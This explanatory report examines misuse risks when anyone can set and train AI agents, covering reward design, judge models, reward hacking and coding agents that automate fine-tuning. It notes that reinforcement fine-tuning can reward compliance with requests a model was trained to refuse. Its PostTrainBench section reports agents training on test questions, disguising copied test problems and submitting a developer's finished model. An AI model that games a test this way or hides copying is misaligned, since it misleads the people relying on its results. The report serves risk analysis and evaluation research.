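# Misuse risks when anyone can set an AI agent's goal and train it

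## What it takes to build an agent for a harmful purpose

An AI agent is a computer system that can plan, reason and use tools to carry out tasks in the real world, to follow the definition in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text of its own. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as opening a web page or placing a phone call, and feeds the results back to it. Misuse of an agent means that somebody deliberately points it at a harmful end, for example fraud or breaking into a computer network. (Accidents, where an agent does harm that nobody asked for, are a different subject.)

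Until a few years ago, building an agent for a new purpose usually took specialists to express the purpose as a number to maximize, gather data, and run the training. Now a user can state a goal in ordinary language, a second model can score progress towards it, and a coding agent (one that writes and runs programs) or a rented service can run the training. This helps fraudsters as well as small clinics. The amount of extra harm depends on what else a harmful agent needs, and on which of those needs used to hold people back.

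Booking appointments by phone is a good harmless example because Google has built an agent for it under both conditions. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) announced a system that phoned hair salons and restaurants. On 20 November 2026, Google described how Duplex now works inside Tasks in Gemini, the part of its Gemini assistant that runs errands.

### Models, training and access to the weights

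A language model's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it produces its own answers, and a rule or model called the reward function gives each one a score, the reward. Training then shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, calls the reward function a "grader".

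Developers also train their models to decline harmful requests. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) explains that this training is why ChatGPT tends to answer a dangerous question with an apology. A company that runs a model on its own machines can add separate filters, but the refusal behavior is stored in the model's weights with everything else it has learned, so further training can weaken or remove it.

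It therefore matters who can change the weights. Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, publish them. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer can't see what they do with it. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 identifies open-weight models as the ones whose misuse is hardest to prevent and trace. Other developers keep the weights and sell a hosted training service. The customer uploads data or a reward function, the provider fine-tunes the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the altered model but never holds the weights. The provider can therefore inspect what customers upload. OpenAI automatically screens training files before a job starts. Microsoft runs a similar service and, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, automatically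 pauses reinforcement jobs when training and grading costs reach $5,000, though the customer can resume them.

A provider can withdraw a hosted fine-tuning service, but anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights keeps them. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

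### Three ways to set an objective

An agent's objective is what somebody directs or trains it to achieve. A user can set it with a prompt, example answers or a reward, and these methods require quite different things from the user.

A prompt is a written instruction that the model processes as it runs, and it doesn't change the model's weights. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026), which announced that Tasks in Gemini was now free in six countries, includes an example about the Woodward family's car. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), the request was to call the two nearest dealerships and get an early Friday service appointment. Gemini found the dealerships on a map, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a slot and added it to the calendar, all in under five minutes.

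The user needed no technical skill for this, only a clear idea of what to ask for, which is a little harder than it sounds. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) points out that if a restaurant offers half past seven instead of seven, whether the agent may accept depends on the instructions it had before it called. A prompt also cannot give a model an ability it lacks, and a model with refusal training may decline the request.

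Example answers suit a user who can show what good work looks like but would struggle to describe it in writing. But someone competent has to produce the examples. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018), an agent for task conversations learned first from expert users who corrected it at every turn. These corrections were expensive, so the researchers wanted as few rounds as possible. Agents trained on examples also tend to be narrow. Queensland Brain Institute's *AI can book a restaurant but don't expect a full conversation* reports that Duplex's output in 2018 depended on the conversations in its training data, so restaurants and hair salons needed different AIs.

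A reward requires no demonstration at all. The user needs a way to score attempts, and the agent needs somewhere to make them. For agents that complete tasks by conversation, the most common hand-written reward function, given by Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, is

*R* = 20*S* − *T*

where *T* is the number of turns in the conversation and *S* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. A booking made in six turns earns 14, a booking made in eleven earns 9, and a failure after eleven turns earns −11.

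The sizes of the rewards affect an agent's behavior more than they appear to. Suppose a difficult booking would take eleven turns and might still fail. Giving up after one turn earns −1, while carrying on earns 20*p* − 11 on average, where *p* is the chance of success. Carrying on is therefore better only if *p* is above one half. *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a success bonus of 15 instead of 20, which raises that threshold to two thirds. A well-trained agent would then abandon more of the hard cases, even though nobody had specified that it should give up sooner. Experts were once paid partly to notice such effects.

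The researchers also had to define success. The restaurant and film agents in that 2017 work succeeded only if their record of what the customer wanted completely matched the customer's true goal and the customer accepted what they offered. Checking this thousands of times with real people would be impractical, so the researchers wrote a simulated customer for the agents to practise on. This was a standard approach. Rojas-Barahona describes training a system against a simulator until its performance peaks, and only then letting humans test it.

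A user still needs a suitable task and reward when the provider runs the training, as OpenAI's conditions for using its service show. Qualified experts working separately should agree on the right answers, and lucky guesses should not score well. The model must also already succeed some of the time, since training has nothing to reinforce if the model always fails. Several dozen to a few hundred prompts are enough for a first attempt. A judge model, which is a language model that rates outputs against a written description, can do part of the scoring. In OpenAI's worked example, half of the reward comes from an exact check of a yes-or-no field and half from another model's rating of the explanation.

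Training an agent on examples requires someone who can do the task, while training it with rewards requires only someone who can tell whether the task was done. This matters for misuse because more people can usually judge a result than produce it. Rewards offer less of an advantage when checking is itself hard or dangerous. For example, no cheap simulator can establish whether a novel weapon would work.

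### The five links

A harmful agent needs the same five things as a harmless one: a stated objective, a model that can pursue it and does not refuse, training or prompting that fits the model to the objective, tools and an environment to act in, and someone to operate it. If any of these is missing, the others accomplish little.

In 2018 an agent's goal had to be narrow. Leviathan and Matias confined Duplex to "closed domains" that could be explored thoroughly, such as restaurant tables, hair appointments and holiday opening hours. Research systems restricted the customer's goal further, to a form with fixed fields. For the bus-timetable service that Rojas-Barahona used, an engineer had chosen the fields in advance, and they were origin, destination, time and route. Users of Tasks in Gemini can describe an errand in free text, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*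 (Faisal, 2026).

The model has changed the most. Google's engineers trained the core of Duplex on a body of anonymised phone conversations, and what came out could book appointments and could not hold a general conversation. Willingness was no issue, because a system like that has almost nothing to refuse. Gemini 4, the family of general models that now runs the calls, can do a great many things besides booking. This reverses the position. Capability comes ready-made, and with a general model much of the protection against misuse rests on what the model declines to do. ("Willing" here means only that the model carries out the request when it could have refused.)

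Adapting the 2018 model to a new kind of call took skilled manual work. Engineers trained the part that interpreted speech separately for each task. Experienced operators then listened to live calls in the new domain and stepped in where necessary, until the system performed well enough to run on its own. For booking, a prompt now replaces most of this work. Fine-tuning can help where a prompt falls short, but according to OpenAI, a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve at it this way, so fine-tuning does not fully substitute for a capable model.

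An agent's tools let it act, and its environment is what it acts on. Duplex's tools included speech recognition, a synthetic voice, and shortcuts that cut the reply delay to under a tenth of a second when the conversation called for it. In 2026 Google supplies all of this, along with connections to more than 60 apps. It also sets terms under which the agent announces that it is an automated system, businesses can opt out, users set spending caps, and each task runs in its own isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer cut off from the others). Someone who wants an agent without these terms has to find the phone line, accounts and payment method elsewhere.

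An agent also needs a human operator to do what it can't. When the 2018 system detected that it couldn't complete a booking, a human operator finished the job. The 2026 version cannot give a card number over the phone, so if the restaurant wants a deposit, the customer has to pay it. The operator of a harmful agent has a larger role. They have to open the accounts, put up money, collect any proceeds and risk arrest, and a better model does little to change most of that.

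### Why the scarce link matters most

Since all five links are necessary, the link that the fewest people can supply limits how many can build an agent. In an invented example, 1,000 people want a booking agent of their own. Of these, 900 can explain clearly what it should do, 400 of the 900 can also connect it to a phone line and a calendar, and only ten of the 400 can also train it, so ten people get their agent. If phone connections become free and effortless, there are still ten. If training becomes free and effortless instead, there are 400, but further improvements in training add no one because the phone line is now the limit.

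A large fall in the cost of training could increase misuse a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what had been stopping people. Misuse should increase more where they lacked skills that a model can now supply, such as writing code or conversing fluently in a foreign language. It should increase much less where they lacked materials, laboratory experience or a way to move stolen money.

People can also buy a link in the chain they cannot make themselves, so a link is scarce only if it is hard both to make and to buy. Underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

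### What falling cost changes

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues expected AI to make attacks cheaper by taking over work that had needed human labour, intelligence and expertise. They expected this to let more people carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. It helps to consider these three effects separately for agents that anyone can direct and train.

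More people can act because less skill is required, which is the step from ten to 400 above. Price plays a part too. Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that Tasks in Gemini was for paying subscribers until 17 November 2026. The free version is rolling out to hundreds of millions of people.

Faster training lets people who can already build agents build more of them. An expert who needs ten weeks to build a booking agent, eight of them for training, could build about five in the same time if training took almost none. If training had filled only two of the ten weeks, the expert could build only about a quarter more. Counting the people able to build agents would miss this increase because their number stays the same.

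Agents can also serve narrower purposes. Building an agent makes sense when its value per use, multiplied by the number of uses, exceeds the cost of building it. Duplex in 2018 required a corpus of phone calls, a team of engineers and a staff of instructors, an expense that made sense only for a type of call that huge numbers of people make. Woodward's request, by contrast, concerned one car on one Friday. The same is true of harmful purposes, so lower building costs increase the number of possible targets. An agent fitted to a single company's procedures, or to speakers of a minor language, would once have cost more than it could bring in.

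## Turning a plain-language goal into a reward

The reward for a phone-booking agent can be written in one line because a booking either happens or it doesn't, and a call lasts only a few turns. Few goals are this easy to turn into a reward. Most research on replacing the expert who writes the reward has used simulated robots, which can practise in thousands of parallel copies and whose success is easy to measure. Much of the evidence therefore concerns robot hands and four-legged robots, though later work has applied the same ideas to language models.

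### Why rewards were hard to write

Suppose somebody wants a robot hand to turn an object to a chosen angle. The obvious reward is one point whenever the object reaches that angle. But an untrained hand almost never does this by accident, so nearly every attempt scores zero. Engineers call such a reward sparse. They usually replace it with a dense one, which also gives points for progress, such as bringing the fingertips closer to the object, and deducts points for spinning it too fast. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot hand trained directly on the measure of success with one trained on a dense reward that experts had written for the task. The first scored 0.03 on that measure and the second scored 11.41.

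Each term in a dense reward needs a weight, and poorly chosen weights can teach the wrong behaviour, as the size of the booking agent's success bonus showed. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of researchers and practitioners in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Of those polled, 92% designed their rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

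The reward function *R* guides training step by step. The fitness function *F*, which somebody has to supply, scores the finished agent on what its designer actually wanted. If *A*(*R*) is the agent that training produces from *R*, the designer must find the *R* that makes *F*(*A*(*R*)) as large as possible. Tuning rewards by hand was slow because the only sure way to judge a reward is to train an agent on it and score the result with *F*.

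When Ma and colleagues gave their automated system a human-written reward to start from, it improved on that reward in every task they tried, including those where the human's reward was poor. They infer that people generally know which quantities matter, such as where the fingertips are, but are less good at combining them into a reward. Knowing which quantities matter is mostly common sense, and a language model can now do the combining, which used to take an expert.

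### Rewards as code

The first systems still relied on experts for much of the work. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) wrote simple reward terms in advance, such as the gap between a robot's height and a target height. The language model GPT-4 used a template to expand the user's request into a fuller description of the movement, then turned that description into code that set the targets and weights. An optimiser planned the robot's movements from the reward in real time, so the robot needed no training. The system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model could only combine ready-made skills. The researchers did not compare the system's rewards with rewards that experts had written for each task.

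Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, dropped the fixed terms and let GPT-4 write the whole reward as a program. The model received a one-sentence goal and a compact description, in code, of the robot and the objects around it. Running the program exposed errors for the model to correct, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, robots trained on these rewards did about as well as robots trained on the experts' rewards, or better. Simulated robots also learned six movements for which no expert reward existed, among them a backflip, with success rates of 94% to 100%. (The researchers judged these from video themselves.)

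Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, made the revision automatic. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives the goal and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each candidate and scores the finished agents with *F*.
3. It picks the best candidate and writes a summary of how each term of that reward, and the score, changed during training.
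4. GPT-4 receives the summary together with the code and writes 16 revised candidates.

Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so a single task could take 400 training runs. Eureka matched or beat the experts' rewards on 24 of 29 tasks across ten kinds of robot, with an average improvement of 52%. Leaving out the training summary cut the average score by 28.6% on the tasks where the researchers tested this, which suggests the model used the results and wasn't just guessing many times. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, which nobody had managed with hand-written rewards.

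The loop has changed fairly little since 2023, but the search has improved. RF-Agent, the system that Gao and colleagues tested on 17 simulated tasks, keeps a tree of every reward it has tried, along with the results, and can return to an earlier design when a later one disappoints. On seven of the tasks they report a normalised score:

(method − sparse) / (human − sparse)

On a scale where an agent trained on the sparse reward scores 0 and an agent trained on the experts' reward scores 1, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 with GPT-4o writing the rewards.

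One task, opening a cabinet, accounts for much of the 2.68 average, so the figure does not mean that RF-Agent's agents were 2.68 times as good. The experts' reward works badly on that task, scoring 0.11, against 0.04 for the sparse reward and 0.79 for RF-Agent. Because the formula divides by the small gap between the experts' score and the sparse reward's, this task alone contributes a score above 10. The last column below averages the other six tasks, recalculated from the published scores for each.

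| Method | Model writing the rewards | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.2 |
| Eureka | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.3 |

So the typical advantage over the experts is closer to a fifth to a third. The 2023 method also goes from doing worse than the experts to doing better when a better model writes the rewards. Since even GPT-4o is old by now, these figures probably understate what current models can do. The search method matters more on harder tasks. On some tasks with two robot hands, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, Eureka reached less than half of the experts' success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the experts.

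Newer systems continue this trend. In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split reward writing between three roles: one tries unusual designs, one stabilises the best design so far, and one combines good designs. They report an average of 2.49 on six tasks, against 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. The cabinet task inflates these averages too, and without it R²E scores about 1.36 and RF-Agent about 1.26. In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Mo (2026) reuses parts of earlier rewards so the search needs fewer evaluations.

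All of these searches still choose between rewards using a success measure that a person supplied. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system designed to work without one. Given a written description of the robot and the goal, a language model proposes and codes three ways to measure success, and the resulting evaluators vote on the candidate rewards. The best of ten runs beat the standard hand-written reward on most of the five tasks tested, but the average run did worse on all five. For a four-legged robot told to run as fast as possible, the average speed was 5.30, against 7.04 for the hand-written reward and 8.07 for the best run.

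The researchers picked the "best of ten" runs using their own measures of success, which LEARN-Opt was meant to replace. A user without such a measure would have to choose another way, perhaps by watching all ten robots. When the researchers gave the system their measure for the running task, the average rose to 7.01, about level with the hand-written reward.

Language models can also learn from reward code. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had one model write 50 reward functions for training a much smaller one on school arithmetic problems. Each was added to three fixed rewards, one of which checked the answer against a key. The best combination raised accuracy from 44% to 66%, and the whole search took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card. They ranked the rewards on the same questions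 they used for the final score, so the gain may be slightly overstated. Three of the 50 rewards ruined the training, mostly because heavy penalties dominated before the model had found any good answers. A random set of five included one of these, and accuracy fell to 2%. An amateur who used the first plausible reward could easily make the model worse.

### Judge models

Some goals are hard to express in code. It isn't obvious, for example, how to write a variable that measures whether an agent is a "versatile" negotiator. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a language model do the scoring instead. They gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's objective and an account of what the agent had just done, then asked whether this met the objective. A short program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

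One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. One user might want an agent that rejects any offer under 30%. GPT-3 could accurately score outcomes against such a preference from a single example with a short explanation, but without the explanation its accuracy fell by about 32% on average. Across this game, some simpler two-player games and a bargaining task, the trained agents were on average 35% more accurate than the baselines, chiefly a small model trained on the same examples. The researchers used agents trained on the true reward as an upper bound. They also wrote the code that turned each game into text by hand. A pilot with ten people made a fairly undemanding comparison, in which users rated an agent trained for their own objective as better aligned than one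 trained for a different objective.

Judges now often work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), this has become a standard way to train language models on tasks whose answers no program can check. Suppose a company wants polite replies to complaints, and its rubric gives one point for using the customer's name, two for apologising and two for not blaming the customer. The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the five available. A reply that uses the name and avoids blame but doesn't apologise gets 3/5, or 0.6.

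A method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then turns the scores into training. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the method calculates an advantage *A*<sub>i</sub> for each reply from its reward *r*<sub>i</sub>:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for politeness, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the wording of the third and fourth replies more likely and that of the first two less likely. Other terms in the method keep each update small and discourage large departures from the starting model.

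Only the relative scores within the group matter. Scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would give the same advantages, so a judge can be far too strict and still train the model correctly, provided it ranks the replies correctly and gets the relative gaps between their scores right. If all four replies score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

The update rule also works the same way whatever the score measures. A company that wanted blunter replies could score each one as 1 minus its politeness, and the four advantages would change sign. The score could also reward a harmful quality, even how fully a reply complies with requests that refusal training taught the model to decline. Any safeguard has to come from the judge, the model's existing training or whoever runs the service.

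### How a stated goal goes wrong

Writing a reward now takes little effort, but the reward may not produce the intended behaviour, partly because ordinary instructions are ambiguous. When Xie and colleagues told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, it learned to lie upside down, which the instruction did not rule out. A plain-language comment about which way the torso should face fixed this. On a cube-stacking task, a couple of rounds of such comments raised success from zero to almost 100%. However, the researchers themselves acted as the user, and comments helped less when the first reward was poor.

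A success measure can also fail to capture what people want. Ma and colleagues trained one simulated humanoid to run using a reward chosen by their usual measure, and another using a reward revised through written human comments. Most of the 20 people who watched both preferred the second, even though it was slower. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what a user intended and what an agent learned the "behavioral gap". In their example, a robot dog told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, because this still earns the reward for moving forward.

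In one test, several reward-writing methods used the same recent model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and were scored on how well a simulated robot dog performed each gait. Eureka's rewards scored 80% on the trot and under 1% on a canter. ROOT, which has a second model watch videos of the trained robot and describe what is wrong, scored 87% on the trot and about 70% on the canter. But two other methods did roughly as well as ROOT on the canter, and people preferred ROOT's robots in only 51% to 63% of comparisons, so watching the result helps unevenly.

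An ordinary reward depends only on the current situation and the action taken, not on which subtask came before. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that such a reward therefore cannot express certain instructions about the order of subtasks and how to carry them out. They add a second, higher-level reward that takes the previous subtask into account, and have a language model write both. Their method still starts from an existing reward for completing the task.

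The robot results also depend on unusually accurate information, since reward code in a simulator can read the exact position of every object. To run their trained agents on a real robot arm, Xie and colleagues needed a depth camera and an image model to estimate where the cubes were. The problem is worse for an agent that deals with people, because no variable records whether a caller was satisfied. A judge model can estimate this from the transcript, but its errors then affect the agent's training.

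### Rewards that agents learn to game

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the reply's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The biases include preferences for long replies, flattery and replies that assert their own quality. Training raises the total score without favouring quality over bias. When the gains come from bias, the agent is gaming the reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

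In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give undeserved credit. They trained a small open-weight model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge applying the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three much stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, or treating something the reply only implied as if it had been stated.

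A better judge therefore helps a good deal, but it can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when the strong judge was used in training, models that graded replies without a rubric preferred the ones from before training. Training had made the replies more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including material, so the model learned to include more.

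There are partial remedies for rubric gaming. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model cannot optimize for a fixed list of criteria. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates the gaming before training and repairs the rubric accordingly. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge, based on how differently the model treats its answers with and without the rubric in view. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's highest scores, so a user can use it to decide roughly when to stop training. The weak judge's scores kept rising to the end, so they gave no such signal.

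### Whether this hinders a malicious user

None of these experiments involved a harmful goal, so their implications for misuse have to be inferred. Gaming probably hinders malicious users most when they cannot tell good work from bad. If someone used a cheap judge to train a model on a technical subject they didn't understand, they would see the score rise and the answers get longer and more complete while accuracy fell.

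Gaming is much less of an obstacle when the person training the agent can see the results. Someone running a fraud finds out fairly soon whether money is arriving, and can then say what is wrong in plain words and train again, as the users of Text2Reward did. Careless training may also be good enough. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after peaking, but still ended well ahead of where it started.

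Malicious users may also care less about how an agent reaches its goal. The robot dog that drags its hind legs does move forward, and someone who only wanted it across the room would count this as a success. A legitimate company has to worry about an agent that offends customers or breaks rules to get a good score, but a fraudster has less reason to worry about these things unless the odd behaviour attracts attention or exposes the scheme. A misread goal may just change who gets hurt and how. An agent that has learned something slightly different from its instructions could harm people its operator never chose, and it may be harder to stop because even the operator doesn't know quite what it will do.

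## How much of the training work is automated, and what it costs

Once somebody has a goal and a way to score it, training still requires preparing data, renting a suitable processor, writing a training program, noticing when it fails and checking the result. Machine-learning engineers used to do all of this, but coding agents can now do most of it for small models, sometimes for less than a dollar.

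### From a typed request to a finished model

In December 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, released a package of instructions and scripts that lets a coding agent fine-tune models on rented machines. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) follows one job from start to finish, with Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent. The user types a single sentence that names a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a public dataset of programming problems. The agent then does the following:

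1. It checks that the data has the format the training program needs.
2. It picks a processor, in this case the cheapest on offer at about $0.75 an hour, and prepares the training script.
3. It shows the user the plan, with an estimate of 20 minutes and $0.30, and waits for approval.
4. It submits the job, then reports progress or diagnoses errors when the user asks.
5. It saves the finished model to the user's Hugging Face account and, on request, converts it to a format that runs on the user's own computer.

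Full-scale training costs more than this demonstration. Hugging Face estimates $1 to $2 for models under one billion parameters, $5 to $15 for one to three billion, and $15 to $40 for three to seven billion. The upper limit on model size is unclear because the announcement first claims support for models of up to 70 billion parameters and later says the service is unsuitable above seven billion. Seven billion is the safer figure because the price estimates stop there.

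The user had little to do here partly because a suitable dataset already existed. Hugging Face says badly formatted data is the most common cause of failed training, and the agent can fix the formatting. Correct formatting doesn't ensure that the examples teach the right behaviour, and a clinic that wanted to train a model on its own booking conversations would have to collect them first. The package also supports reinforcement fine-tuning with GRPO, for tasks where a program can check the answers.

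Another Hugging Face tool, ml-intern, automates more of the work. It can search research papers, launch training jobs, log the experiments and publish the result, according to KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern*. Roucher, in *ml-intern*, adds that it repairs and creates datasets, and reports that it raised a model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, by 22 points in ten hours. Much of such a gain can come from teaching a model to answer in the right format, so the model may not have learned much science.

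### What agents achieve without supervision

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can post-train a model without human help. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Each agent received a base model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre processor that rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour. The agent had to raise the model's score on a particular test, finding its own data and writing its own code. There were 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models with seven tests, which ranged from school arithmetic to medical advice.

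In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started with a model that solved none of 20 sample programming problems. It found a dataset online, filtered out anything resembling the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, well short of finishing. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, tracked down a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and began a final round with 48 minutes left. The final model solved 37.3% of the test problems. The run cost $4.62 in model fees for the agent, plus up to $30 for the processor.

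In the March 2026 paper the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the developers' own instruction-tuned versions 51.1%. (A later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent.) These averages give each test *i* a weight proportional to

1 / (instruction-tuned score<sub>i</sub> − base score<sub>i</sub>)

so tests on which the developers' own training helped least count most. Competition mathematics makes up about 23% of the total, and function calling only about 7%. Function calling means turning a request into a correctly formed command for another program. A booking agent does this when it enters a name, date and time into a calendar.

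The 7.5% baseline makes the agents' gains look larger than they are, because base models often fail a test by giving answers in the wrong format. This is why they score 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would earn 25%. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and did no training, the same base models averaged 18.1%.

The models that Opus 4.6 trained were far ahead on only one of the seven tests, function calling, where they scored 75.9% and the untrained models given worked examples in the prompt scored 1.7%. On the other six, the trained models were slightly ahead on two and behind on four. So in early 2026 the best agent could reliably teach one new skill, and its other gains were about what a better prompt would have achieved.

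Newer agents do better, although their scores aren't directly comparable with those from March because the benchmark's makers released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official version 1.1 scores, including 27.2% for GPT-5.5 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives a slightly lower score for Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest among the ordinary coding agents in its comparison. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 64% on programming, for example, compared with 13% for the base models and 71% for the developers' versions. These comparisons stop at models from around the middle of 2026, so the best current score is probably higher.

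Agents still seem weak at deciding what to try. They readily repair code and rerun training but rarely revise their first strategy, according to research by Lim and colleagues cited in *RSI-Prime* (2026). Written guidance based on what experienced people do can partly remedy this. *AutoTrainess* (2026) provides such guidance as reusable instructions for planning, data, training and evaluation, and the same agents perform better with it than without it. *TrainExplorer* adds a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time, so that the agent can see the effect of each change. This raised the score of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 from 31.7% to 39.0%.

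A malicious user also needs an agent that will cooperate, and commercial ones may not. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside organisations tested Claude Fable 5, it refused some prompts, and others went to a less capable model. An open-weight agent avoids this problem if it's capable enough. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small one with 35 billion parameters, completed a training run on only 15 of the 28 tasks. Gao, Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 324 recorded sessions in which stronger models had successfully trained other models. After that, it completed runs on all 28 tasks, and its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the 27.8% they measured for GPT-5.5 at a medium effort setting. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger open-weight model, scored 36.4% in the same tests without this fine-tuning. Withholding commercial agents would therefore slow a determined user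 less than it would have a year ago.

### Scores the agents didn't earn

Agents sometimes raised their scores by cheating. When Rank and colleagues had a judge model audit the code and data from an extended set of runs, it flagged 23 violations by five agents. Most often, the agent had trained the model on the test questions. MiniMax M2.5 loaded a science test of 448 questions and repeated it ten times so that the model would memorise it. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After repeated failures with one model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished version instead.

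The benchmark gives a flagged run the untrained model's score, so cheating that the judge catches doesn't raise the published averages. Someone working alone has no such judge. If they also lack technical skill, an agent could give them a model that scored excellently because it had memorised the answers, and they wouldn't find out until it failed on real work.

Kimi's shortcut, however, would suit most users. PostTrainBench forbids it because the benchmark is meant to measure training. Outside a benchmark, there is little reason to start from a raw base model when the developer's instruction-tuned version is free to download. The user then starts at roughly 51.1%, and the agent only has to add whatever is missing.

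### One narrow skill or broad quality

Agents have already trained models to outperform the developers' versions on single skills. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's instruction-tuned version scores 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. This result is more surprising because Hugging Face had trained its version specifically to use tools.

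The first result is somewhat suspect, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test data in its function-calling runs. (The public dataset has a portion labelled "train" that contains the test questions.) But in later work, *TrainExplorer* also scored higher than the developers' versions on function calling, averaging 92% across all four base models against their 85%. Rank and colleagues' explanation is that a developer has to make a model good at conversation, reasoning, safety and many languages at once, whereas the agent spent ten hours on one test.

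For misuse, the ability to train a model for one narrow task probably matters more than the ability to improve it broadly. A harmful agent usually has one job, and its operator can download a model that is already broadly capable. The operator still has to fit that model to the job, which is the part of training that agents do best. Narrow training reduces general ability, but that wouldn't matter much to an operator unless the job involved unscripted conversation.

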